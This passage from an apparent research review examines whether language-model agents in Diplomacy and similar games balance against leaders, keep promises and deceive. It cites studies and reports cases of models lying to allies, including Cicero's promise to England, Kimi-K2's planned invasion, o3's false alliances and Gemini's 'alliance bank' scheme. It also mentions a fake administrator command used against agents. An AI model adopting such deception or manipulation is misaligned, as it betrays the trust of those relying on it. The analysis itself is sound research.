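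A 2011 experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker offers a rough comparison with people. Its human peasants left an average of $13.41 of the $30 that each could take. In the first round of Borah's game, GPT-4o's peasants left $18.00, o3's left $10.20 and o4-mini's left $3.00. (Borah describes these figures as the amount left in the whole pool, but the kings took more than that on average, so the figures only make sense as amounts per peasant.) Both o3 and o4-mini showed less restraint than the humans, even though the humans played a single round and the agents had up to 11 more to protect.

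### Talk of a common enemy

Agents might learn to balance through training if balancing helps them do well. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to play full-press Diplomacy and looked for changes in how it wrote. They ran its transcripts through a separate language model and used a sparse autoencoder to break that model's internal activity into features that people can label. One of their hypotheses was that the agent increasingly built alliances around shared enemies during training.

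The evidence for this was weak. Yan and colleagues showed volunteers two passages and asked which came from later in training, first without a hypothesis and then with one. With the shared-enemies hypothesis, volunteers were right 75 percent of the time, 27 percentage points more than without it. But Yan and colleagues collected only 277 responses for 18 hypotheses, or about 15 each across both conditions, and they report no significance test for this hypothesis alone. When language models judged the passages, a related feature that included appeals to a "common threat" raised accuracy by 20 points, but the increase was not significant (p = 0.337).

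A shared enemy also may not be the leader. In one example, France proposes joint action against Austria and adds, "My conquest of Germany is nearly complete", so a growing power is recruiting help for its next conquest. The volunteers benefited even more, by 41 points, from the hypothesis that the agent became more hostile to Germany over time. Germany borders France, so this hostility could be part of an ordinary border war.

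The rewards gave the agent little reason to learn balancing. It earned 1 point for each centre it gained, lost 1 for each centre it lost, and received a smaller bonus for holding more than it started with. Games lasted only ten phases, and the agent earned nothing for preventing another player's win, so a leader's growth affected its reward only if the leader took centres from it.

### Counting attacks on the leader

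O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, came closer to measuring alliances through moves. In their game, which resembles Risk, four players fight over 12 territories, and the first to control two secretly assigned regions wins. They ran 82 games with one human and three agents, then agent-only games from the same starting positions. One of their measures compares the opponents a player attacks with those it negotiates with, and a higher score means less overlap.

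The agents averaged 0.930 and the humans 0.845. Humans also negotiated with more opponents, 1.94 per game compared with the agents' 1.60, and switched more freely between cooperating with a player and attacking it. Stopping a leader often requires this flexibility, since a player may have to make peace with an enemy and turn on a partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest agents, was about as flexible as the humans. When O'Neill and colleagues told agents to deal with only one opponent, the agents' win rate fell from 22.2 to 16.7 percent.

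The agents also promised to send troops to an opponent much more often than humans did, 0.382 times per deal compared with 0.063. This is risky because the first player to finish wins. But players see only their own territories and those next to them, and do not know one another's goals, so the agents may not realize that they are helping the leader. The overlap measure does not show whether the players that the agents attacked were ahead.

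Diplomacy suits this question better because everyone can see who is leading. A simple balancing score would be the share of the other players' attacks that are aimed at the leader, minus the share expected if each unit chose at random among the rival-held centres within its reach. An attack here is an order to enter a rival's centre or to support another unit in entering one.

Suppose France leads with 12 centres, including London, Belgium, Holland, Munich and Venice. The other six powers hold the remaining 22, and in one turn their units make these eight attacks:

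| Order | Rival-held centres in reach | French share | Aimed at France? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English fleet in the North Sea attacks London | London, Belgium, Holland, Denmark | 3/4 | Yes |
| German army in Berlin attacks Munich | Munich | 1/1 | Yes |
| German army in Silesia supports the attack on Munich | Munich, Warsaw | 1/2 | Yes |
| Italian army in Rome attacks Venice | Venice | 1/1 | Yes |
| Italian army in Trieste supports the attack on Venice | Venice, Vienna, Budapest, Serbia | 1/4 | Yes |
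| Austrian army in Tyrolia attacks Trieste | Munich, Venice, Trieste | 2/3 | No |
| Austrian army in Budapest supports the attack on Trieste | Trieste, Rumania | 0/2 | No |
| Russian army in Galicia attacks Budapest | Vienna, Budapest, Rumania | 0/3 | No |

Five of the eight attacks, or 62.5 percent, target France. These units can reach only nearby centres, many of which are French, so the earlier baseline of 39 percent, which assumed random attacks anywhere on the map, is too low here. The fractions in the third column add up to about 4.17, so random choices among reachable centres would aim about 4.17 of the eight attacks, or 52.1 percent, at France. The balancing score is 62.5 − 52.1, or about 10 percentage points.

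The orders to the armies in Berlin and Rome add nothing to the score, because those armies had no other rival's centre to attack. The Italian army in Trieste adds the most, because it helped attack France when it could have attacked one of three Austrian centres. Austria's attack on Trieste lowers the score, since two of the three centres its army could reach were French. It also harms the coalition by cutting Trieste's support, so the attack on Venice fails if a French unit is defending it.

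A score of 10 points from one turn means very little. If each unit picked its target at random and independently, five or more of the eight attacks would hit France about 36 percent of the time. A researcher would need many turns from many games to see whether the score rises as a leader grows.

The balancing score also needs a second measure alongside it, because it ignores units that do nothing. In the example, six units could reach a French centre and five of them attacked one. If another four units within reach had stayed put, only half would have attacked, but the score would be the same. The agents that held those four back could be passing the buck, or they could be weak models, since many of the smaller models that Duffy and colleagues tested ordered their units to hold more than half the time.

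Human games would provide a baseline for both measures. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares people and models by the tactics in their messages, but calculating a balancing score requires only the positions and orders. A researcher could therefore compare human games of full-press and no-press Diplomacy to see whether people are more likely to turn on a leader when they can talk to each other.

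## Cicero and the dispute over its honesty

The most closely studied full-press games between people and a machine involve Cicero, a program that Meta built in 2022. Its language model was very small by current standards and only wrote messages, while a separate planner chose the moves. The chat models that Duffy and colleagues tested do both. Cicero is still relevant because its designers tried to make it honest, and researchers disagree about whether they succeeded. Honesty matters in a coalition against a leader because the members could gain by breaking their promises to each other, so the coalition can only hold if they can trust those promises to some degree.

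### How it chose its moves and its words

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, trained Cicero on games that people had played on the website webDiplomacy. About 40,000 of these games included messages, almost 13 million in all. In each turn Cicero went through the following steps:

1. A model trained on the human games estimated how each player was likely to move, given the board and that player's conversation with Cicero.
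2. The planner adjusted these estimates, since players also tend to prefer moves that are good for them. It then picked the move that promised Cicero the best score.
3. For each player it was writing to, Cicero paired its own planned move with a plausible move by that player that would help Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues call this pair an intent.
4. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote messages to fit the intent. If Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with the other player's support, for example, the message might ask for that support.
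5. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or gave away too much.

Cicero repeated the planning whenever it sent or received a message. When time ran out, it played its latest plan.

The planner also had to stay close to human play. A chess program can learn everything it needs by playing against itself, but a Diplomacy program needs human allies, and self-play can produce habits that no person would understand. An earlier program trained through self-play was superhuman in a two-player version of no-press Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people.

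Cicero's planner therefore models each player as seeking a high score, with a penalty for departing from what people usually do. A number *λ* sets the size of the penalty. If people choose a move with probability *τ* and its expected score is *Q*, the planner assigns it a probability proportional to *τ* × exp(*Q*/*λ*).

Suppose that in some position people hold 80 percent of the time and attack 20 percent of the time, although attacking is worth 0.05 more on a scale where the whole game is worth 1. The planner expects an attack 29 percent of the time with *λ* at 0.1 and 97 percent of the time with *λ* at 0.01. According to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), Cicero used *λ* values from 0.001 to 0.3, before some adjustments, to prepare for both players who follow habit and players who calculate their best move.

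Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Cicero averaged 25.8 percent of the points in a game, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4 percent. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game. Nobody told the opponents that they were facing a program, and none of them wrote a message during the games suggesting that they had noticed.

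### The promise to England

Meta's team took two main steps to keep Cicero honest. The language model always based its messages on the move Cicero planned at that moment. The team also tried to remove lies from the data that taught Cicero which moves a message implied. For each turn in the human games, they estimated how likely the other player was to complain next turn with something like "you lied to me", and they dropped the 5 percent of turns where a complaint was most likely.

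Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* (2022) reported that team member Mike Lewis went further, writing that Cicero's design meant it would "never intentionally backstab", although it sometimes changed its plans. The reasons for this design were partly practical. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes another team member, Adam Lerer, who said they had abandoned deception because Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would harm it later.

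In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the published transcripts and called Cicero an expert liar. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, a definition that does not require a program to have beliefs or intentions. In their main example, Cicero played France. Cicero and Germany discussed moving into the North Sea against England. Cicero then promised to support England if anyone attacked there. Once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany to go ahead and mentioned that England was counting on French help.

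One explanation is that Cicero meant to deceive England. Park and colleagues argue that it cannot simply have changed its mind, because it made the promise after planning the attack. But Cicero had no component for planning a lie. Its message to England was designed to follow from its current move, so a deliberate lie would have had to bypass that design.

Cicero could send misleading messages without any explicit plan to deceive. When experts checked 126 unfiltered messages, about 7 percent did not match Cicero's plan, and the filter meant to catch such mismatches found only about two-thirds of them in a test. Another filter compared eight possible messages by how the recipient would probably react. If the differences were large enough, it discarded the three that were worst for Cicero's planned move. A message that left England unguarded would pass this filter more easily than one that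 put England on alert, so the filter could favor misleading messages.

Another explanation is that Cicero may have planned the attack, switched to helping England during their conversation, and then switched back. *We need to talk about Cicero*, another LessWrong post, concedes that this is technically possible but rejects it as an absurd way to think about deception, since England ends up misled either way.

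This explanation is less far-fetched given how Meta ran the league games. To save time, Meta used a separate machine for each conversation, and a new message interrupted only the machine handling that sender's conversation. The machines writing to England and Germany could therefore have been working from different plans for a while. Park and colleagues' argument, which relies on the order of the messages, is weaker if Cicero did not have a single, continuous plan.

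The explanation that best fits Cicero's design is that it never treated promises as binding. When choosing its final move, it added a small term, 0.003 × ln *τ*, to each option's expected score, where *τ* is how likely a person would be to make that move after the same conversation. A promise could affect Cicero's choice only by changing *τ*.

Suppose that after the promise to England, the model gave a supporting move 99 times the probability of joining the attack. The bonus for keeping the promise would then be 0.003 × ln 99, or about 0.014. An average player earns one-seventh of the points, or 0.143, so a gain of about a tenth of an average score would be enough for Cicero to break the promise. This fits Brown and colleagues' description of the bonus as a preference for consistency among moves of similar value.

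Cicero's promises about later turns were even less connected to its planning, because the planner chose moves only for the current turn and a model that imitated people supplied the later ones. Two more of Park and colleagues' examples involve such promises. As France, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon suggested to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. In both cases, Cicero could have made the agreement without planning to keep or break it, because people often make such agreements in similar positions.

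When Russia asked why Cicero had attacked, it answered that it had expected Russia to attack first. This answer is poor evidence of Cicero's motive, because the planner chose the attack and the language model wrote the explanation. Bakhtin and colleagues report that intents could not properly control some of what Cicero wrote, including explanations of its own actions.

Park and colleagues also cite Cicero's claim, after a ten-minute outage, that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. They suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. It is more likely that Cicero was imitating human players. Brown and colleagues report that the model often made up details about its personal life because human players chat about theirs, and that they blocked about 100 words and phrases to limit this and similar problems.

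The transcript alone is not enough to explain what happened in the North Sea, but knowing Cicero's intent when it wrote to England would help. If Cicero was already planning the attack, the message contradicted its plan. If it was planning to support England, the plan changed afterwards. England could not see Cicero's intent, but if Cicero then withheld its support, it betrayed England under any of the three explanations, because betrayal only requires acting against a promise. The writer Gwern, quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, similarly calls honesty a property of a whole system, since honest parts can combine to produce deceptive behavior.

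Meta's claim is therefore defensible as a description of how Cicero wrote each message, but misleading about what an ally could expect. An honest player who changes plans can warn anyone relying on the old plan. No rule required Cicero to do this, and its filters would tend to discard a warning that helped an opponent defend itself.

### How often it broke its word

Park and colleagues chose striking examples, so we cannot tell from them how common such cases were. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* by running 24 new games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The people knew that programs were taking part. Games usually lasted 14 turns, with ten minutes of negotiation per turn.

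Before each negotiation, the researchers recorded the moves each player planned. A separate program then extracted promises and suggestions from the messages. It counted a broken commitment when a player promised a move and did not order it. It counted a successful persuasion when a player ordered a suggested move that had not been in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
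|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero was less deceptive than people. But their figures are shares of all messages, including small talk, and Cicero sent about twice as many messages per game as a person did. The difference nearly disappears when broken commitments are counted per player. Cicero broke 130 commitments across 99 seats, or 1.3 per game, while people broke 98 across 69 seats, or 1.4 per game. The best measure would be the share of promises that each side broke, which requires a count of all promises.

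About half of the broken commitments the detector flagged were false alarms, and it missed about 29 percent of the real ones. It could check a promise to move a fleet to Sweden but not a promise of alliance. In one game, a human playing Italy deceived Cicero, which was playing Turkey, by agreeing to work together, and the detector could not catch it. It might also have missed Cicero's broken non-aggression agreement with Russia. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) instead flags proposals that are likely to be deceptive, using a model from Cicero that estimates rewards.

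People suspected Cicero more than these counts would justify. They marked 14.4 percent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. They also admitted to lying to it more often, in 5.3 percent of the messages they sent it and 2.0 percent of those they sent other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues give these rates as 3.7 and 0.6 percent because they divide by all the messages people sent, and people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other. Players could usually tell by the end of a game which opponents were programs, so they may have felt freer to lie to a machine that they thought would not hold a grudge.

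### Strategy or negotiation

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games even if every seat had had an equal chance. Cicero still did much better than people when playing some countries. As Austria, it averaged 7.9 centres at the end of the game, compared with 1.0 for people.

Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute this success to strategy. They tested the role of communication in 180 games between copies of Cicero, with three copies in each game able to send messages and four unable to. The messages were either Cicero's normal ones, only those about moves, or random messages from old games. The most helpful type added about 0.2 centres, which was indistinguishable from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, called what Cicero said over a game "garbage" in USC Viterbi's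 *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024).

The test probably understates the value of talking, because other copies of Cicero were the hardest players to persuade. Brown and colleagues ran similar simulations against programs that imitated people, and silent agents did badly even with excellent strategy. The imitators had learned to associate many friendly messages with friendship, so the quantity of messages seemed to matter more than their content. In the league games, Cicero's units also supported other players' units more effectively after negotiation than they would have under the plans it made at the start of the turn. Pairs of people still coordinated better than Cicero did with other players.

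Talking therefore seems to have helped Cicero cooperate without giving it unusual influence over people. Its suggestions changed a person's move about half as often as another person's did. This would be a weakness in a coalition against a leader, because the members have to talk each other out of moves they had already planned.

### What keeps an agreement alive

Honesty in a game depends partly on what happens to players who break their word. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind studied this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), using agents that had no natural language. Pairs of agents could agree on contracts for the next turn. In one version, a contract was a promise not to attack each other. In another, it specified every move both agents would make.

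When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. Kramár and colleagues then added deviators, which signed contracts but could break them. The more sophisticated kind looked for its best move assuming that its partner would keep the contract. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

The researchers tried two defenses. Some agents stopped making deals with anyone who had broken one. Others, called sanctioning agents, worked against the offender for the rest of the game. They chose the move that maximized their own chance of winning minus the offender's. Suppose one move would give a sanctioning agent a 16 percent chance and the offender 25 percent, while another would give them 14 and 20 percent. The differences are −9 and −6, so the agent picks the second move, which lowers its own chance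 by 2 percentage points and the offender's by 5.

When most players used sanctions, deviators won less often than sanctioning agents. Kramár and colleagues then tuned a deviator to choose the best time to break its word against six sanctioning agents. It kept 99.7 to 99.8 percent of its contracts and won only 1.0 to 1.7 percent more often than the sanctioning agents. When it did break a contract, it usually did so late in the game, when the gain was large and the others were too weak to retaliate. It won just over half of the games in which it did this.

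This was strategic honesty, since the agent kept its promises because breaking them would have put it at a disadvantage. Cicero's planner had no comparable way to account for the harm of losing trust. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it did not model how its messages would affect relationships over the rest of a game. People who remembered a betrayal could still punish it, but Cicero's planning would not have accounted for that punishment when it broke a promise.

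The arrangement was not fully stable, because punishment also harms the agents that carry it out, so each has a reason to leave it to the others.

### What this says about balancing

Punishing a deviator is different from balancing against a leader. A sanctioning agent turns on any player that breaks a contract with it, even a small one, but has no reason to sanction a leader that keeps its contracts. This is dangerous because a player can behave well while others can still stop it and break its word once they cannot, as the tuned deviator did. Players who waited for it to betray them would often have acted too late.

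Cicero's league results are also weak evidence about balancing, because a player can score well by leading, by stopping a leader or by taking centres from weak neighbours. A solo win earned all the points. Otherwise, the game ended after 1908 and each player's share of the points was proportional to the square of its number of centres. In the earlier example of a leader with 12 centres and rivals with 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3, a three-centre power would have 3.9 percent of the points. Taking a centre from the leader would raise its share to 7.5 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for taking one from another three-centre power. The rule gave players only a slight reason to target the leader rather than another power, unless a solo win was close.

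The transcripts contain hints that people balanced against Cicero. After Cicero broke its agreement with Russia, the human player told it that it was now obviously a threat to everyone. A player would use that argument to build a coalition, but the remark does not show that one formed. In the game with the promise to England, Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up, so any effort to contain it failed.

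Even if Cicero turned on leaders, the cause would be hard to identify. Its planner learned from human games and then improved through self-play that kept it close to human habits. It could have balanced because that was a good move in the position or because people usually do. Its behavior is also weak evidence of what a chat model would do, since Cicero's language model did not choose its moves.

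Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) later removed that division in *DipLLM*, but their program plays no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot exchange messages. They fine-tuned a language model to choose an order for one unit at a time. In games among several programs, it averaged 23.0 percent of the points and Cicero's no-press version averaged 20.8 percent. Neither used its planner's search during play. Xu and colleagues estimate that they needed only 1.5 percent as much training data. Their result shows that a language model can handle the strategy, but games without messages cannot show whether the model would keep a promise or persuade others to join a coalition.

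Wongkamjan and colleagues' games could provide a better test because they include both the moves players planned before negotiating and their final orders. A researcher could calculate the balancing score from the previous section for both sets of moves. If attacks shifted toward the leader after negotiation, talking would have helped players balance. The researcher would also need to compare games led by Cicero with games led by a person. In an earlier no-press experiment, some people told Meta's researchers that they had tried to identify the program in order to attack it, so players might unite against a leading Cicero because it is a machine rather than because it is winning.

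## Promises and betrayal among general-purpose models

Cicero's broken promises were hard to interpret because one part of the program made them and another chose its moves. A general-purpose chat model does both, but it can still break a promise for different reasons. It may have planned to deceive, found a better move afterwards or written an order that the game rejected, and in some games nobody can win without turning on an ally. A promise that the model chose to break is better evidence of how it would treat partners elsewhere than one broken because of the game's rules or a rejected order.

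### Counting broken promises in Diplomacy

Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models, each of which played France in eight full-press games. One instance of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types: defense (mainly non-aggression pacts), neutrality in somebody else's conflict, offense (joint attacks) and support for another player's units. When it found several promises, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about. A second instance of GPT-4o then compared that promise with France's next orders. The researchers told it to look for attacks on the other player, support for somebody else's attack, and failure to do what France had promised.

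On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 percent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2 percent, with Qwen3 and Mistral-Small in between. The type of promise made a larger difference than the model:

| Type of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash broke | Qwen3 broke | Mistral-Small broke | Kimi-K2 broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Defense | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
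| Offense | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| Support | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood how much each promise would limit their strategy, since they kept the promises that restricted them little and broke the ones that restricted them most. A simpler explanation is that a player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but must submit the right order to keep a promise of support or a joint attack.

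Combining the rows, weighted by how often each model made each type of promise, helps distinguish the two explanations. Gemini and Kimi-K2 broke promises to act (offense and support) almost equally often, 62 and 63 percent of the time. Gemini broke 13 percent of its promises of restraint (neutrality and defense), while Kimi-K2 broke 36 percent. Most of the gap between their overall rates therefore comes from promises of restraint. Breaking these is harder to explain as a mistake, because a unit with an invalid order stays put and attacks nobody.

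Broken promises to act are much weaker evidence of treachery. The game engine rejected between 6 and 14 percent of models' orders in the benchmark. If a joint attack takes two correct orders and each has a 14 percent chance of being invalid, the promise fails 26 percent of the time without any bad faith. That is well short of 60 to 78 percent, but models could also fail in other ways. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9 percent of the time under the original prompt, so it would often have missed an attack it had promised. Most models rarely used support orders. According to a warning in the harness, agents would not see the full negotiation log when they wrote their orders, so a model could forget a promise it had left out of its summary.

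The judge also introduces errors. Under its instructions, the judge counted conditional offers and phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as promises. If France offers to support Germany on the condition that Germany leaves Burgundy, and Germany stays, France breaks no promise by withholding support. However, the instructions for the second step do not mention checking whether the other player met its condition.

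To test the judge's reliability, Duffy and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 50 messages at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The three versions agreed 84 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for lucky agreement, was 0.5. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, so the figures imply that chance alone would have produced 68 percent agreement:

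(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

This is moderate consistency for one model judging the same messages three times. The judgments could still be wrong, because the model could make the same mistakes each time and the researchers report no comparison with human judges. The overall betrayal rates are therefore best read as how often a model's orders did not match what it had discussed.

The tracker can also miss betrayals because it looks only at the next set of orders. In one game, Kimi-K2 as France told Italy in the fall of 1906 to pull back two armies or face a full-scale attack. In return, France would move an army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarized zone in the Alps. Italy, played by Devstral-Small, complied. France invaded anyway in the spring of 1908, and its private diary described moving the army in Tuscany against Rome. No rule required the invasion, and the diary leaves little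 doubt that it was intentional. Comparing the 1906 agreement with the 1906 orders would have shown no violation.

There is little sign that breaking promises helped overall. In the Diplomacy benchmark, Kimi-K2 broke far more promises than Gemini 2.5 Flash but scored only 1.1 points higher, well within the margin of error. Mistral-Small also broke more promises than Gemini and scored 8.4 points lower. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and a model's skill at writing orders affects both its score and its ability to keep promises.

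Intentions would be easier to judge if researchers recorded them before the move. Boyd-Graber and colleagues did this by having human Diplomacy players label whether they meant each of 17,289 messages truthfully. The chat models' harness collects similar data by prompting every agent, after each negotiation, to note the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. Comparing those notes with the orders would separate planned betrayals from forgotten or botched promises, but Duffy and colleagues do not report that comparison.

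### Lies, apologies and ordinary persuasion

Duffy and colleagues tested whether lying improves relations, using the isolated Turkey described earlier. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini each played Turkey with instructions to use one of six methods: reason, a sincere apology, a lie, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or the fake administrator command. Each model ran 20 trials per method, and any improvement on a rating of "Enemy" counted as a success. Apologies and lies worked markedly better than reason or the two appeals. The fake command succeeded about as often as the best ordinary method but shifted ratings more than twice as far. GPT-4.1 mini achieved little with the other methods. The researchers assigned the lies, so the test did not measure a model's willingness to lie, and it ended before any unit moved. In the published version, Duffy and colleagues limit their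 warning about manipulation to Mistral-Small "and possibly other models".

People who do well in Diplomacy use many kinds of persuasion. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* sorts messages from human games into eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport, reasoning, apologizing and sharing information. The study used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to label the messages, after checking several models against three expert annotators on 128 messages. Every tactic was associated with gaining centres in the same year. Concrete discussion of moves had the strongest correlation (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20).

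These relationships are weak: a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in centres gained. Success could also lead to the messages as easily as result from them. For example, a player who has just taken an ally's centre has a reason to apologize, which could help explain why apologies went with gains. Eventual winners also used more of the tactics than losers, even among players with the same number of centres.

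Models used a different mix of tactics from people, and fine-tuning them on human games brought their style closer to that of people. None of the eight labels records whether a message was true or whether its sender later kept a promise, so a model could learn to negotiate like a person without becoming a more reliable ally.

### Long deceptions and costly loyalty

Slow betrayals like Kimi-K2's are prominent in accounts of the 18-model tournament that Every launched in June 2025. Every's newsletter *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?*, from the same month, reports dozens of games lasting up to 36 hours each. Every reports that OpenAI's o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns before betraying its partners, that Anthropic's Claude models preferred peace even when it meant certain defeat, and that Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when it was losing.

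Diplomacy allows both styles. A player can hardly win without taking centres from others, but it can attack players it has promised nothing to, and it can settle for a draw. If these descriptions are accurate, o3 chose to deceive its allies and Claude accepted a worse result to avoid doing so. However, the accounts are selections of memorable episodes and don't show how often each model behaved this way. Duffy and colleagues did not include o3 or any Claude model in their promise tracking.

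In its introduction to the tournament, Every credits the most successful models with learning to lie and betray. For o3, at least, strategy could plausibly explain the success instead. Its lead over Kimi-K2 was, if anything, larger in the no-press games described earlier, where it could not lie to anyone.

Claude's loyalty would make it a dependable coalition member, but it could also protect the leading player. If a loyal model's closest ally is approaching 18 centres, the model can help balance against that ally only by betraying it. A low betrayal rate could therefore be a sign that a model fails to balance.

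### When the rules require a break

Some games leave no such choice. In 1950, John Nash and three other game theorists designed *So Long Sucker*, in which four players play and capture colored chips. A player who runs out of chips can stay in only if another player donates one, so players need allies. Since only one player can win, any alliance that survives to the end must break. The rules do not require lying, however, because two players could openly agree to cooperate until the others are out and then fight.

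*So Long Sucker*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes 162 games that its author ran in January 2026 with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. The main claim is that GPT-OSS dominated short games and Gemini dominated long ones, so simple tests underestimate a model's ability to deceive. Apart Research's *Deception Scales* gives the win rates for games with and without messages:

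| Type of game | Gemini won | GPT-OSS won | Kimi won | Qwen won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (3 chips), no messages | 9.3% | 67.4% | 4.7% | 18.6% |
| Short (3 chips), with messages | 34.9% | 32.6% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Long (7 chips), no messages | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Long (7 chips), with messages | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

The post contrasts GPT-OSS's 67 percent win rate in short games with Gemini's 9 percent, but those figures come from games where the models couldn't talk. When they could, the two were nearly tied in short games. Gemini's rise to 70 percent in longer games also happened without talking, so lying cannot explain it. Gemini was probably better at planning over a longer game.

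Talking may have given Gemini an extra advantage. In short games, its win rate rose from 9 to 35 percent once the players could send messages. These percentages are consistent with 43 games with messages and 43 without, in which case the increase from 4 wins to 15 would be unlikely to be chance. The long-game percentages are consistent with samples of only ten, where a difference between 7 and 9 wins could easily be luck. The evidence that talking helped is therefore stronger in the short games, but the post's argument depends on it being stronger in the long ones.

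Players could also write private thoughts, and the author found 107 cases in which these contradicted a public message. In one, a model privately planned to ally with Blue, eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue, while publicly inviting Yellow to work together. Such contradictions are good evidence of a planned lie, but they did not reliably lead to success. Kimi had 38, close to Gemini's 41, but won none of the long games with messages.

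The post treats GPT-OSS differently because the model never used the private channel. It classes the model's promises as bullshit rather than lies, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk produced without regard for the truth. But a model can reason without using the private channel, so an empty channel is weak evidence that GPT-OSS had no view of what was true. Apart Research's figures also include nine private contradictions for GPT-OSS, which is hard to reconcile with zero recorded private thoughts.

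Gemini's most elaborate deception was an "alliance bank". Gemini offered to keep other players' chips safe and return them later, then announced that the bank had closed. The rules required Gemini to outlast its allies, but not to obtain their chips through a false promise.

In 16 further games among four copies of Gemini, the alliance bank never appeared. The copies discussed a "rotation protocol" for taking turns, and each won about a quarter of the games. The post concludes that Gemini exploits weaker models and cooperates with its equals. The even win rates are weak evidence for this, because four copies of one model should win about equally often whether they cooperate or cheat. The change in their messages is better evidence, although copies of one model may also favor the same proposals without judging anyone's strength.

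In the social deduction game Blood on the Clocktower, players on a secret evil team must mislead the others to survive. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes models on the evil team carrying out creative joint schemes. These games measure skill at deception, but lying because an assigned role requires it doesn't show that a model would lie to an ally in Diplomacy.

Vote-out games allow more loyalty. *Elimination Game Benchmark* (lechmazur, 2025) ran one in which eight models talked publicly and in private pairs before each secret vote, and the eliminated players chose the winner from the last two. Two allies can both reach the final, so the rules do not force them to vote against each other before then.

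The benchmark records a "buddy betrayal" when a model betrays a player it has talked to privately. This is a looser standard than a broken promise, since two players can talk without agreeing on anything. It may also make some betrayals unavoidable. With three players left, each must vote against one of the other two, so a model that has talked privately with both must vote against a buddy.

Some of the models' stated reasons for these votes follow the logic of balancing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often cited alliances that could dominate the game or players who posed a long-term threat. In one message, Claude 3.7 Sonnet called a player its closest ally but said it had to break with that player, who was too strong to face in the final rounds. But the models also gave many other reasons, such as a partner being unpredictable or too cautious, and the players they called threats may not have been in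 the lead.

Betrayal was also risky because the victims joined the jury. According to summaries of their reasons, jurors repeatedly cited integrity and fairness and faulted losing finalists for being self-serving. A model could therefore reach the final by betraying an ally and then lose the deciding vote. Lechmazur reports betrayal rates and final places separately, without testing whether one predicts the other. The models date from March 2025 or earlier.

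### Planned and unplanned breaks

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates intention from action more systematically. Five agents played each of six simple games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced an action, and then chose what to do after seeing everyone's announcements. Breaking an announcement carried no penalty. Shi and colleagues counted a broken announcement as premeditated if it had already differed from the agent's private plan.

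They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, first in groups of one model and then in mixed groups. In groups of one model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate of broken announcements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
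| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

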